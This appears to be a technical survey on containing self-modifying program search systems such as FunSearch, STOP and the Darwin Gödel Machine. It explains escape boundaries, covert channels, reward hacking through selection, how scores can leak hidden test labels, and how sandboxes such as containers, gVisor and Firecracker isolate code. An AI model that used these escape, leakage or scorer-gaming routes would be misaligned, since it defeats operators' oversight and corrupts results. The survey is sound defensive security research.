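# Sandboxing and Containment of Self-Modifying Program Search Systems

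## How program search works and what must be contained

A program search system is software that writes programs, runs them, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. Researchers use such systems to look for algorithms that are hard to invent but easy to score, and in most current systems a large language model writes the programs. A self-modifying system also rewrites the code that conducts the search. Both kinds of system run a great many programs that no person has read, so operators run those programs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can read, write, contact and consume. Containment is the wider task of keeping the effects of the search within limits the operators chose. Those limits must protect the scoring code as well as the outside world.

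### One turn of the loop

Bin packing is an easy example of the loop. The problem is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin the moment it arrives. A common rule, best fit, puts the item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) started from best fit and used FunSearch, their system at Google DeepMind, to search for a better rule.

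FunSearch started from a short Python program with four functions. `main` feeds in the items one by one. `solve` gets a rating for every bin with room for the item and picks the highest-rated one. `evaluate` checks that the finished packing is valid and returns the negative of the number of bins used, so fewer bins give a higher score. `heuristic` computes the ratings and is the only function the search may change. Each version of `heuristic` is a candidate program. The scorer is `evaluate` together with the packing problems it runs on (other papers call it an evaluator, a grader or a utility function). The improver is the code that proposes new candidates, here by prompting a language model. The archive stores earlier candidates, from which the improver picks parents.

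A turn begins when the improver draws two earlier versions of `heuristic` from the archive, favoring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt, the weaker one first, and ends the prompt with the header of a third version, which the model then writes. A separate machine runs the new version on a set of packing problems and combines the scores, typically by averaging them. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid packing, and stores the rest. The archive consists of several islands, populations that evolve separately. From time to time, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands. The turn repeats until the model has produced about a million samples.

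One of the bin-packing rules FunSearch found is six statements long. It starts every bin at 1,000 points and subtracts the bin's free space multiplied by the space that would remain after packing. It then multiplies the best-fit bin's rating by the item's size and subtracts the fourth power of the remaining gap. Suppose an item of 40 units arrives when one bin has 55 units free and another has 90. Best fit chooses the bin with 55 and leaves a gap of 15, which can't be filled if no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule rates that bin at −43,625 and the emptier one at −3,500, so it puts the item in the emptier one. If the fuller bin had 45 units free, its rating would be 30,375 and the item would go there. A reader of the code can work out why the fourth power helps, but FunSearch kept it because the score went up, before anyone had read the code.

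Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that, on the benchmark set OR1, the heuristic found by program search used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 5.81% more for best fit. On problems with 100,000 items, the excess was 0.03% for the discovered heuristic and 3.79% for best fit.

Later searches have needed far fewer evaluations. In *POETS* (2026), a FunSearch-style system named EvoSearch reproduced the bin-packing result with 100,000 evaluations instead of a million, using a far smaller model. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) needed only about 90 evaluations per run, at a model cost of at most $4.50, and reduced the average excess on OR1 to between 2.9% and 4.1%. It did so by giving the model more freedom. Its improver is an agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop, and it writes and runs its own test scripts between formal evaluations. As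 a result, fewer unread candidates reach the scorer, but unread code now also runs on the improver's side.

### What self-modification adds

FunSearch's improver was written by people and never changes, so one review covers the whole run. A self-modifying system treats its improver as another candidate that the search can change, so a single review is no longer enough.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave the idea a compact form. Let L be a language model, s a solution (in practice, source code) and u a utility, a function that assigns a number to any solution. An improver I is a program that takes all of these and returns what should be a better solution, s′ = I(u, s, L). The seed improver asks L for several rewrites of s, runs u on each and returns the best. To rate an improver, Zelikman and colleagues try it on a set D of tasks, each a pair (u,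 s), and average the results:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), with the sum running over the pairs (u, s) in D.

This average is the meta-utility. It works like any other utility, except that the solutions it grades are themselves improvers. An improver can therefore work on its own source code with û as the goal, and that is the whole update rule:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

For bin packing, s would be best fit, u would be minus the number of bins, and û(I) would be the average quality of the packing rules that I produces. In the first round, the seed improver requests several new versions of itself, runs each one on the task of improving packing rules, and is replaced by the version whose rules performed best.

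The nesting of programs is what matters most for containment here. To grade one candidate improver, the system has to run it, and the candidate then calls the model and runs packing rules that the model has just written. The candidate also calls the utility u directly, because STOP passes it to the improver as a working function. STOP also passes a description of the utility, usually its source code. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code with plain English, non-trivial improvements became rarer. This is awkward because the text that helps a model improve a program also shows how the program is scored.

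The Darwin Gödel Machine applies self-modification to whole coding agents. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes and use testing instead. The system therefore needs a sandbox, because it has to run a change to find out whether it is beneficial.

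The search starts from one agent, a body of Python code around a language model, with tools for running shell commands and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high benchmark scores and few children. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark run and proposes a feature, and the parent writes that feature into its own code. The system then tests the resulting child on the coding benchmark. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if its score is mediocre, because its descendants may perform better. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

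One part of that improver was still handwritten: the step that turns logs into an instruction for the parent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that step. A hyperagent is a single editable program made of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent has access to the archive and past evaluations and decides on its own what to change. As they ran, these programs developed a performance tracker and a persistent memory that stores notes from one generation for later ones.

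The changes to the meta agent also carried over to new work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and had them produce graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 iterations, the best graders' score had risen from 0 to a median of 0.63. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the task agent. A fault in the meta agent's learned procedure for making changes would presumably carry over too.

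| Part | FunSearch | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate program | One function inside a fixed skeleton | Any solution program | The agent's own Python code | Task agent and meta agent |
| Improver | Fixed | Rewritable | Rewritable, except the step that writes instructions | Rewritable, including the self-modification procedure |
| Parent selection | Fixed | No archive between rounds; the latest improver is the parent | Fixed, like archive maintenance | Fixed in the main experiments, editable in a preliminary one |
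| Scorer | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |

An entry of "fixed" means that the search, by design, does not offer the part for editing. A candidate with a shell might still be able to alter the scorer, depending on where the scorer's files are stored and who has permission to write to them, which a table of editable parts does not show. A fixed part may also become editable later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues keep the scorer fixed partly to prevent candidates from gaming it, but they name editable evaluation as a direction for future work.

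### Three boundaries

The first boundary separates the candidate from its host, the machine that runs the sandbox. Code that crosses it can read credentials, delete files, or stop other work on the machine. It can also falsify the logs an investigator would use to reconstruct what happened. FunSearch runs 32 evaluators on one server, so a candidate that escaped there would be on the same machine as dozens of other evaluations. A breach of the host tends to compromise the remaining boundaries too, since the host usually has a network connection and often holds the scorer.

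A breach of the boundary between the candidate and the network largely harms outsiders. A program with open egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox) can leak private data, attack someone else's system, or fetch the answers to the benchmark. A data leak can't be undone, unlike damage to a host, which an operator can rebuild from a backup.

This boundary is harder to enforce when the candidate needs outside resources. A packing rule takes a number and an array as input and needs no network access, but a coding agent has to reach its language model and often needs software packages. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran their agents in Docker containers, which are groups of processes with a restricted view of the machine. The agents had no general access to outside networks, but they could install packages from a mirror, a local copy of public package collections. If a mirror has its own internet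 connection, it may become a transitive path, a route out through a permitted service.

A breach of the boundary between candidate and scorer makes the result meaningless, even if it doesn't damage the machine or harm anyone outside it. The search then keeps building on the false result. This boundary is thin in FunSearch's bin-packing specification because `heuristic` and `evaluate` are functions in the same Python program.

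Information can also leak from the scorer to the candidate. Peng and colleagues keep their test problems hidden. They now also withhold printed output and full error messages from the agent, because a candidate could use these to send back statistics about the hidden data. They rely on access rules in their own software, not an operating-system sandbox. Their bin-packing runs predate the restriction on feedback, but an audit of them found no access to the evaluator or the hidden problems.

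The Darwin Gödel Machine deliberately includes SWE-bench's private tests in the prompt for its instruction-writing step, although the agent never sees them while solving a task. The prompt also asks for improvements that are not specific to any one issue or repository, but this request is a weak safeguard against information from the tests reaching the agent's next version.

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. A program can do this by breaking into the scorer, but it can also do it without crossing any containment boundary if the scorer lacks a necessary check. For example, if a candidate program controlled the whole packing and the scorer counted bins without checking that every item was in one, programs that left items out would score best.

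### Why trouble needs no intent

Some ordinary bugs in generated programs do damage on their own. An infinite loop can tie up a processor, and a script with a wrong path can delete the wrong folder. Time limits, memory limits and a restricted workspace contain most of this damage. Bugs that happen to raise a program's score are more troublesome.

A buggy packing rule might overwrite the array it receives. In FunSearch's specification this does no harm, because `solve` gets a copy. NumPy, the library that holds the array, makes one whenever code selects elements by a list of positions. If the skeleton passed the original array instead, the rule would change the record of free space that the scorer uses to count bins. Some versions of the bug would make used bins look empty, and these would get excellent scores unless the validity check caught the discrepancy.

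A large search will probably find such a bug if it exists. If one candidate in 100,000 contains it, and candidates are independent, a search with 100,000 evaluations has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once, and a search with a million can expect about ten hits. This rate is invented for illustration, and nobody knows the true one for a given scorer. Selection then spreads the bug. The improver puts the high-scoring program into its prompts, the model writes variations on it, and on FunSearch's islands its copies replace populations that didn't have the bug.

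The formula for choosing parents in *Hyperagents* makes the takeover easy to calculate. An agent with score α and n children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where m is the mean score of the three best agents. Take an archive in which the best honest agents score 0.30, and let one childless agent score a false 1.00. The mean m rises to 0.53, and the false agent outweighs an honest, childless one by about 11 to 1. As its children accumulate its own weight declines, which is what the second factor is for. But the children may inherit the fault, and they start with no children of their own. Once three agents score a false 1.00, m is 1.00 as well, and each childless cheat outweighs each childless honest agent by about 550 to 1. No step in this process involves a plan to deceive.

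A held-out test, whose problems and results are kept from the search, catches some of these cases. It exposes a packing rule that has merely adapted to the training problems, but not one that corrupts the bin count. Such a rule corrupts the count on new problems too, unless a separate, untouched scorer does the counting. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues similarly concede that the unseen test tasks in their own set-up prevent leakage but do not rule out gaming of the training score.

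So far the improver's changes have been close to random, and random changes are poor at finding an escape that takes several steps. A program that completes only some of the steps scores no better than one that completes none, so selection does not favor it. A capable language model does not need rewards for partial progress, because it can read the surrounding code, guess where it is weak, and write all the steps at once.

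The choice of model can determine whether program search helps. In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues found that the same loop improved performance with GPT-4 but worsened it with GPT-3.5. They also measured how often the generated code bypassed a sandbox. In one of the *AgenticEvolve* runs, the agent generated 400 packing problems and found that 58% of the best-fit rule's waste lay in gaps too small for any item. It built a new rule around that finding, tuned it privately, and cut the excess on the hidden problems from 6.55% to 5.39% with its first submission. Nothing in that procedure is specific to bin packing, so an agent that was also good at finding security flaws could use it to find weaknesses in the harness around it.

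If a flaw turns up once in 100,000 candidates, a run of 90 evaluations has about a 0.09% chance of encountering it. If a better model raises the rate to one in 1,000, the chance rises to almost 9%. These figures count only submissions. An agent that may run ten experiments before each submission gets up to 900 more executions per run, which it can use to learn about its surroundings without going through the scorer.

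## What theory says confinement can and cannot guarantee

In the early 1970s, many users often shared one computer, and any of them might run a program that tried to read or alter the others' data. The concepts that computer scientists developed to deal with this threat still apply to a sandbox for program search.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote. The customer can't deny the service access to the data because the service needs it to do its work. The confinement problem is to stop the service from passing the data to anyone except the customer. In a program search, the candidate program is the service and the operator is the customer. The private data may be hidden test answers, passwords or unpublished source code.

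Lampson divided the possible leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels. A storage channel is anything the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a file. A legitimate channel is an output the service has to produce anyway. Lampson's example is the bill, since the service's owner has to see it and the service can encode data in the amount. A covert channel is a side effect that wasn't intended for communication. For example, a service can switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use while a second program on the machine measures how fast everything runs. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the switching has some effect on the measured speed.

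Storage can be hard to recognize. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. On these systems, a service with only read permission for a file can open and close it to send a signal to any program that tries to write to it. Lampson described how two programs can exchange a stream of bits this way.

The simplest remedy, a ban on calling any other program, is impractical because even a request to the operating system is a call. Lampson instead proposed that a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts the other program or confines it too. This rule covers the language model and the package mirror that a coding agent uses. The caller has to determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system has to enforce that choice, for instance by slowing the program down. Enforcement may take substantial resources, and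 Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels slows a system unreasonably. Fixing bugs doesn't remove covert channels, which *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes as typically a side effect of a properly working trusted computing base (all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold). But a covert channel needs a receiver. A packing rule that runs alone on a machine without a network connection has none, whereas FunSearch's 32 evaluators share a server.

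Lampson's rules first require a confined program to be memoryless, so that it can't keep information from one call to the next. He considered this requirement easy to meet, but a self-modifying system can't meet it, because it improves by keeping information. What one agent learns goes into its source code, its notes or the archive, and its descendants inherit it. Even if an operator wipes the sandbox after every run, the information survives in the code that the run produces. If one generation sees the hidden tests and a later generation has network access, the tests can leave the system even though no single run had access to both. The operator therefore has to confine the whole line of descent, not just each run.

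### The reference monitor

Lampson's confinement problem concerns only secrecy. He set aside services that do their work badly, partly because he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He also noted that the customer can at least point to the wrong output. In a program search, the operator judges the output by its score, and a candidate program that can write to the scorer can falsify that score. So the operator has to control what candidates can write as well as what they can leak.

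Anderson (1972) produced *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force with a panel of experts. The study assumed a malicious user who has legitimate access to a computer and can write any program. Its central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor compares each attempt with a matrix of permissions that has a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each object (a thing it acts on). An implementation must meet three requirements: programs can't tamper with it, it runs on every access, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

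Anderson used the Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the time, to show how a design can fail all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs depended on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check didn't cover every access. If the operating system counts as the monitor, the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded against it. Anderson held that when testers find no way in, a system's security is still unknown.

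For a self-modifying coding agent, the matrix might look like this:

| Subject | Agent's source code | Archive | Hidden tests | Score record | Permission matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent working on a task | Read | None | None | None | None |
| Agent rewriting itself | Read and write | Read | None | Read | None |
| Scorer | None | None | Read | Write | None |
| Operator | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |

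Under such a matrix, the agent can rewrite all of its code without gaining any permissions, because the monitor checks operations rather than source code.

The protection disappears if the candidate and the scorer run as one subject, as in FunSearch's bin-packing specification, because a monitor in the operating system can't distinguish the candidate's writes from the scorer's. It also disappears if the agent may edit the script that starts its own sandbox. Under Anderson's rule, any program that escapes checking becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze. Code that changes in every generation can't meet that standard, because each edit puts the previous analysis out of date.

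### What undecidability rules out

Another approach is to examine each program before running it and reject the dangerous ones. Rice's theorem limits what this can achieve. If a property concerns what a program computes rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise allows it to act. Such a strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that decides whether program R does harm when run on input D. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I and then performs a harmful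 act. The new program does harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm could be used to decide whether T halts, for every T and I. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so neither Harm nor a strategy that depends on it can exist.

The proof is valid, but a sandbox doesn't need Harm. A monitor can let the program from the proof run T and block the harmful act if the program ever reaches it, so nobody has to know in advance whether it will. A time limit also removes the question of halting, because running a program for an hour shows whether it halts within an hour. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on isolation themselves at one step, where they assume that running T harms nobody because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world.

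The disagreement is about what containment means. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that stops every harmful program and permits every harmless one. A sandbox does not meet the second requirement, since it also blocks programs that would have used the network harmlessly. Lampson likewise accepted that a program that works when unconfined may not work under confinement. He regarded confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program.

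Alfonseca and colleagues ask for more than isolation because the machines they consider take the state of the world as input and have to act on the world to be useful. Cutting off all contact would forfeit the benefits. A bin-packing rule can be useful without such contact. A coding agent falls between the two, and each permission it receives moves it closer to the machines in the paper.

The theorem matters most at the end of a search, when someone takes the resulting program out of the sandbox to use it. The operator has to judge how the program will behave in situations that no run-time check has covered, and no general procedure can do this for every program. Short code can be unpredictable too. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

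Operators can still get a guarantee if they accept only programs that come with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) advocate this approach, known as proof-carrying code, in *Provably Safe Systems*. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small checker verifies the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker may reject safe programs that lack a proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a checker for the Metamath proof language takes only about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro let the AI write the program and the proof but never the checker, which must be tamper-proof for the same reason as Anderson's monitor.

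A formal guarantee covers only what its specification includes. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but they leave requirements such as not driving humanity extinct for later. They acknowledged in 2023 that automatic verification wasn't yet powerful enough for their plan.

### Rewrites that require a proof

The Gödel machine also acts only on proofs, but it has to prove that new code is useful, not that it is safe. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed it as a program with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the initial software and a utility function u, typically the expected sum of future rewards. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

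u(state if the machine switches now) > u(state if it does not switch).

The machine carries out the rewrite only then. The right-hand side includes everything the machine might find by searching longer, so a rewrite that passes is also better than waiting for another one.

The utility function is part of the software, so the machine may rewrite that too. But the u in the inequality is the present function, so the machine can install a new function only after proving that the switch leads to more utility by the present one. Switching to a function that gives enormous rewards for nothing would normally lead to less, because the machine would stop working for the rewards that the present function counts. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't switch to such a bogus function.

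This condition preserves the goal as its designers wrote it, including any mistakes. If u adds up reward signals that arrive at an input, a rewrite that seizes control of the source of those signals may be provably useful under the current u. The condition also rules out every improvement that the machine can't prove useful, which in some environments means all of them.

Decision theorists have studied the same problem without requiring proofs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can change their own utility functions. Suppose a packing agent expects to use 40 bins, for a utility of −40, and can replace its utility function with one that always returns 0. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it expects 0 and makes the change. An "ignorant"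 agent judges by its present function but overlooks that the change will affect its behavior. It expects to use 40 bins either way, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present function, but it predicts how it will act after the change. If it predicts that it would pack carelessly and use 60 bins, it compares −60 with −40 and declines.

Everitt and colleagues proved that realistic agents make only changes that are harmless according to their current utility function. The proof assumes that the agents choose perfectly and understand the effects of their changes, which nobody can assume of a language model editing a large program.

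Systems that accept changes based on score lack this protection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, if a change altered how the scorer counts, the altered scorer would score that change. Selection would then favor the same changes a hedonistic agent would. An operator can restore the old standard by keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach, but the protection then comes from access control, not the rule for accepting changes.

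Even a scorer that the agent hasn't tampered with checks only the cases it runs. If a rewritten agent misbehaves on one task in 1,000, a test with 60 tasks will miss the fault 94% of the time. A Gödel machine has a proof before it runs new code, and that proof takes into account all later behavior, including later rewrites. Schmidhuber contrasts this with his earlier success-story algorithm, which measured rewards after each self-modification and undid changes that hadn't improved them.

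### Leakage through the score

An operator who keeps the scorer out of reach still has to return scores, and each score carries information about the hidden tests. As with Lampson's bill, the operator can narrow this channel but can't close it without stopping the search.

The amount of leakage has a simple upper limit. Suppose the search submits N programs one after another and each receives one of m possible scores. The complete record of scores is then one of at most mᴺ sequences, so it carries at most

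log₂(mᴺ) = N log₂ m bits.

The search may choose each program based on earlier scores, but this doesn't raise the limit, because the record already includes those scores.

Suppose a hidden test has 200 yes/no labels and the scorer reports the number of correct answers. There are m = 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, so each score carries up to 7.65 bits. A search with 1,000 evaluations can receive up to about 7,650 bits, while the labels contain only 200 bits.

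The search can easily recover all 200 labels in 201 evaluations. It submits any set of answers and then flips them one at a time. Each flip raises the count of correct answers if the new answer is correct and lowers it if the old one was.

Selection can do almost as well without deliberate probing. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random, the search reverses the answers of every program that scores below half, and the programs then vote on each question. After the reversals, each program is right on only about 53% of the hidden questions, but the majority vote is right on about 96%. On new questions, the vote would be right half the time.

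The number m must include every outcome the search can distinguish, including differences in running times, timeouts and error messages. A 100-byte error message whose text the candidate controls can carry 800 bits, more than a hundred of the scores in this example carry together. The feedback restriction in *AgenticEvolve* narrows this channel.

Coarser scores help, but even pass-or-fail reports can leak 1,000 bits over 1,000 evaluations, five times what the labels contain. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reduces the leakage by reporting a new score only if it beats the best reported score by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old best. It rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of five percentage points, the reported score can take only 21 values and never falls, so 1,000 evaluations can produce only C(1020, 20) sequences of reports and leak at most about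 139 bits. Flipping one answer changes the score by half a percentage point, which usually doesn't affect the report, but a submission right at the margin can still reveal a label.

The same counting shows how large a hidden test should be. For one program chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its score on n randomly drawn labels is off by more than ε: it is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). If the search can end with any of K programs, the probability grows by a factor of at most K. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

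n ≥ (ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, a single program chosen in advance needs 738 labels. If the operator reports 1,000 scores, each to the nearest half point, K can be as large as 201¹⁰⁰⁰ and the formula gives about 1.06 million labels. The Ladder reduces this to about 20,000. Smaller tests may work in practice, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

The Ladder also withholds much of the guidance that a search needs. FunSearch beat best fit on the OR1 problems by about half a percentage point, an improvement that a five-point margin would hide. A smaller margin gives the search more guidance but also leaks more information.

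*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the search may use one data set freely while the operator keeps a second one hidden. If a program's results on the two sets agree within a threshold, the method returns only the result on the open set, which reveals very little about the hidden one. Otherwise, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. The method also adds noise to the comparison, so that no single hidden example has much influence on the response. Each disagreement uses up part of a budget, and when the budget runs out, the operator needs fresh data.

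A search can therefore score many programs that generalize well, but only a limited number that overfit the open data. That limit depends on the size of the hidden set, and 200 labels would allow very few. Both remedies also assume that the hidden cases are a random sample of those the program will encounter later, which may not be true of a hand-picked benchmark. Both restrict only what the scorer reports, so a candidate that can open the label file can obtain all 200 bits in one run.

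## Isolating generated programs from the host and the internet

To keep a candidate program away from the answer file and the internet, the operator needs a monitor between the candidate and everything else. Real sandboxes only partly meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis. They range from a short check of the candidate's source code to a separate virtual machine, and differ mainly in how much software must be free of exploitable flaws and how long they take to start.

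### Checks on source code

The lowest-overhead method checks a candidate program's code before running it and rejects forbidden constructs. *Funsearch*, a public port of FunSearch by the GitHub developer kitft, uses this method. By default, candidates may import six packages, among them NumPy and Python's mathematics and random-number libraries. The checker rejects functions that open files or run text as code, including NumPy's functions for loading and saving arrays.

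Banning names works poorly in Python because a program can often reach the same function by several routes. Each permitted package also exposes the modules it has imported. kitft warns that anything the problem specification imports becomes available to the evolving function, and concedes that there are "many ways around" the checks.

The trusted computing base is large for such a small tool. It includes the checker, the Python interpreter and every permitted library, and much of NumPy is compiled code that the checker doesn't inspect. A candidate that passes the check has all the permissions of the process it runs in. The check also can't stop an infinite loop or limit memory use. But it adds almost no overhead, doesn't interfere with GPUs and prevents many accidents, so it is a reasonable filter to use in addition to a sandbox.

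### Limits in the operating system

To open a file, start another program or make a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has several ways to restrict these requests. Namespaces give a group of processes their own view of the files, processes and networks on the machine. Cgroups cap the group's use of memory and processor time and the number of processes it may start. A seccomp filter blocks particular system calls, and Landlock limits which files and network ports a process may use.

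*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a tool for running commands that AI agents write. The tool needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces every rule that the operator can state in advance, such as which folders are readable. A supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which host it wants to contact.

After such a supervisor reads the address from the program's memory and approves it, another thread of the program can replace the address before the kernel reads it. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this by copying the address once, checking the copy, and using that copy to make the connection itself.

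Wang and Zheng found that a trivial command took about 6 ms to run in the sandbox on a workstation, 5 ms more than without it. The Redis database ran as fast inside the sandbox as outside, within measurement noise. When the supervisor had to handle network messages, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay would slow a busy database, but it is tiny compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

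Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of forbidden and permitted actions, and all ten gave the result the policy required. The checks show that the rules take effect, but not that a determined program can't get around them. The trusted computing base still contains the entire host kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. Their memory limit counts the address space a program requests, and they consider cgroups stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. They recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for hostile code from many customers.

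### Containers

A container engine such as Docker combines these kernel features with an image, a packaged file system that holds the program and its libraries. This makes containers convenient, but the program inside still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) attributes containers' weaker isolation, compared with virtual machines, to this shared kernel.

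Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one Linux server, each with its default settings. Daytona, the product built on ordinary containers, shared the host's kernel, so any kernel flaw that an ordinary program could trigger also threatened the host. Daytona also ran without a seccomp filter, although container engines can apply one. Describing a safeguard only as a "container" therefore doesn't specify which limits were in force. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that language models can also find and exploit weaknesses in the containers they run in, and the strongest model tested saturated the benchmark.

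Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Isolation accounts for very little of that time. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the kernel's isolation features added minimal delay, and Wang and Zheng attribute Docker's slow start to preparing images and namespaces. In their tests, Redis in Docker reached 76% of its normal throughput.

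Containers are the simplest way to give a generated program access to a GPU, because the operator can expose the device and its driver to the program. The driver then becomes part of the trusted computing base. It is a large body of code that runs with the kernel's privileges and accepts complicated requests from the program.

### User-space kernels

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go. It intercepts the candidate's system calls and answers most of them itself. A companion process called Gofer passes requests for files to the host. A candidate that wants to exploit a flaw in the host kernel has to get through Sentry first, or find a flaw that Sentry's own requests can trigger.

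Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Sentry's filter allowed it to make 84 different system calls to the host. Sentry used 41 of them during a test with common data-analysis libraries. The trusted computing base therefore consists of Sentry, Gofer and the parts of the host kernel that handle those calls.

gVisor's developers acknowledge that this design runs fewer applications and adds overhead to each system call. A packing rule should lose little speed because it does arithmetic and makes few such calls, but a coding agent that runs a project's test suite opens thousands of files and should slow down more. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an agent deployment in healthcare, puts gVisor's overhead at roughly 20% to 40% for sequential file reads and 2 to 5 ms for opening a network connection. Ant, the Chinese payments company, reported better results in a post on the project's own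 site (gVisor, 2021), where 70% of its applications lost less than 1% to overhead and another 25% lost less than 3%. Ant had first tuned gVisor for its own workloads, so a new user shouldn't expect the same figures.

The operator must also choose how gVisor intercepts system calls. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the option based on KVM, Linux's support for virtual machines, intercepts calls with little overhead but runs poorly inside another virtual machine. Many rented cloud servers are themselves virtual machines. gVisor can also pass a limited set of requests to Nvidia's GPU driver, but this again exposes the driver to the candidate program.

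### MicroVMs

A microVM runs the candidate on a separate guest kernel, which handles the candidate's system calls. The processor's virtualization hardware keeps the guest out of the host's memory, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies a few simulated devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presented the monitor of that name, which Amazon built for its Lambda service. *SideKernel* (2026) lists E2B and Vercel, two commercial hosts of AI agent sandboxes, among Firecracker's users.

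Firecracker is small because it leaves out many features. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described a virtual machine with a network device, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resets, and reported a start-up time under 125 ms on one of its large servers. The design excludes graphics, accelerators and direct access to the host's hardware, so a candidate program in Firecracker can't use a GPU. In early tests, Firecracker was also far slower than the underlying disks because it handled disk requests one at a time. Other virtual machine monitors can give a whole GPU to one virtual machine, but they have more devices to secure and usually start more slowly.

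*SideKernel* argues that a candidate cannot reach the host kernel in this design because it would first have to escape the monitor. The host kernel is still part of the trusted computing base, because it runs KVM and serves the monitor's requests. Andronchik and Lokhmakov observed 13 different system calls from Firecracker, whose filter permits 55. In the same test, the container made 62 and had no filter.

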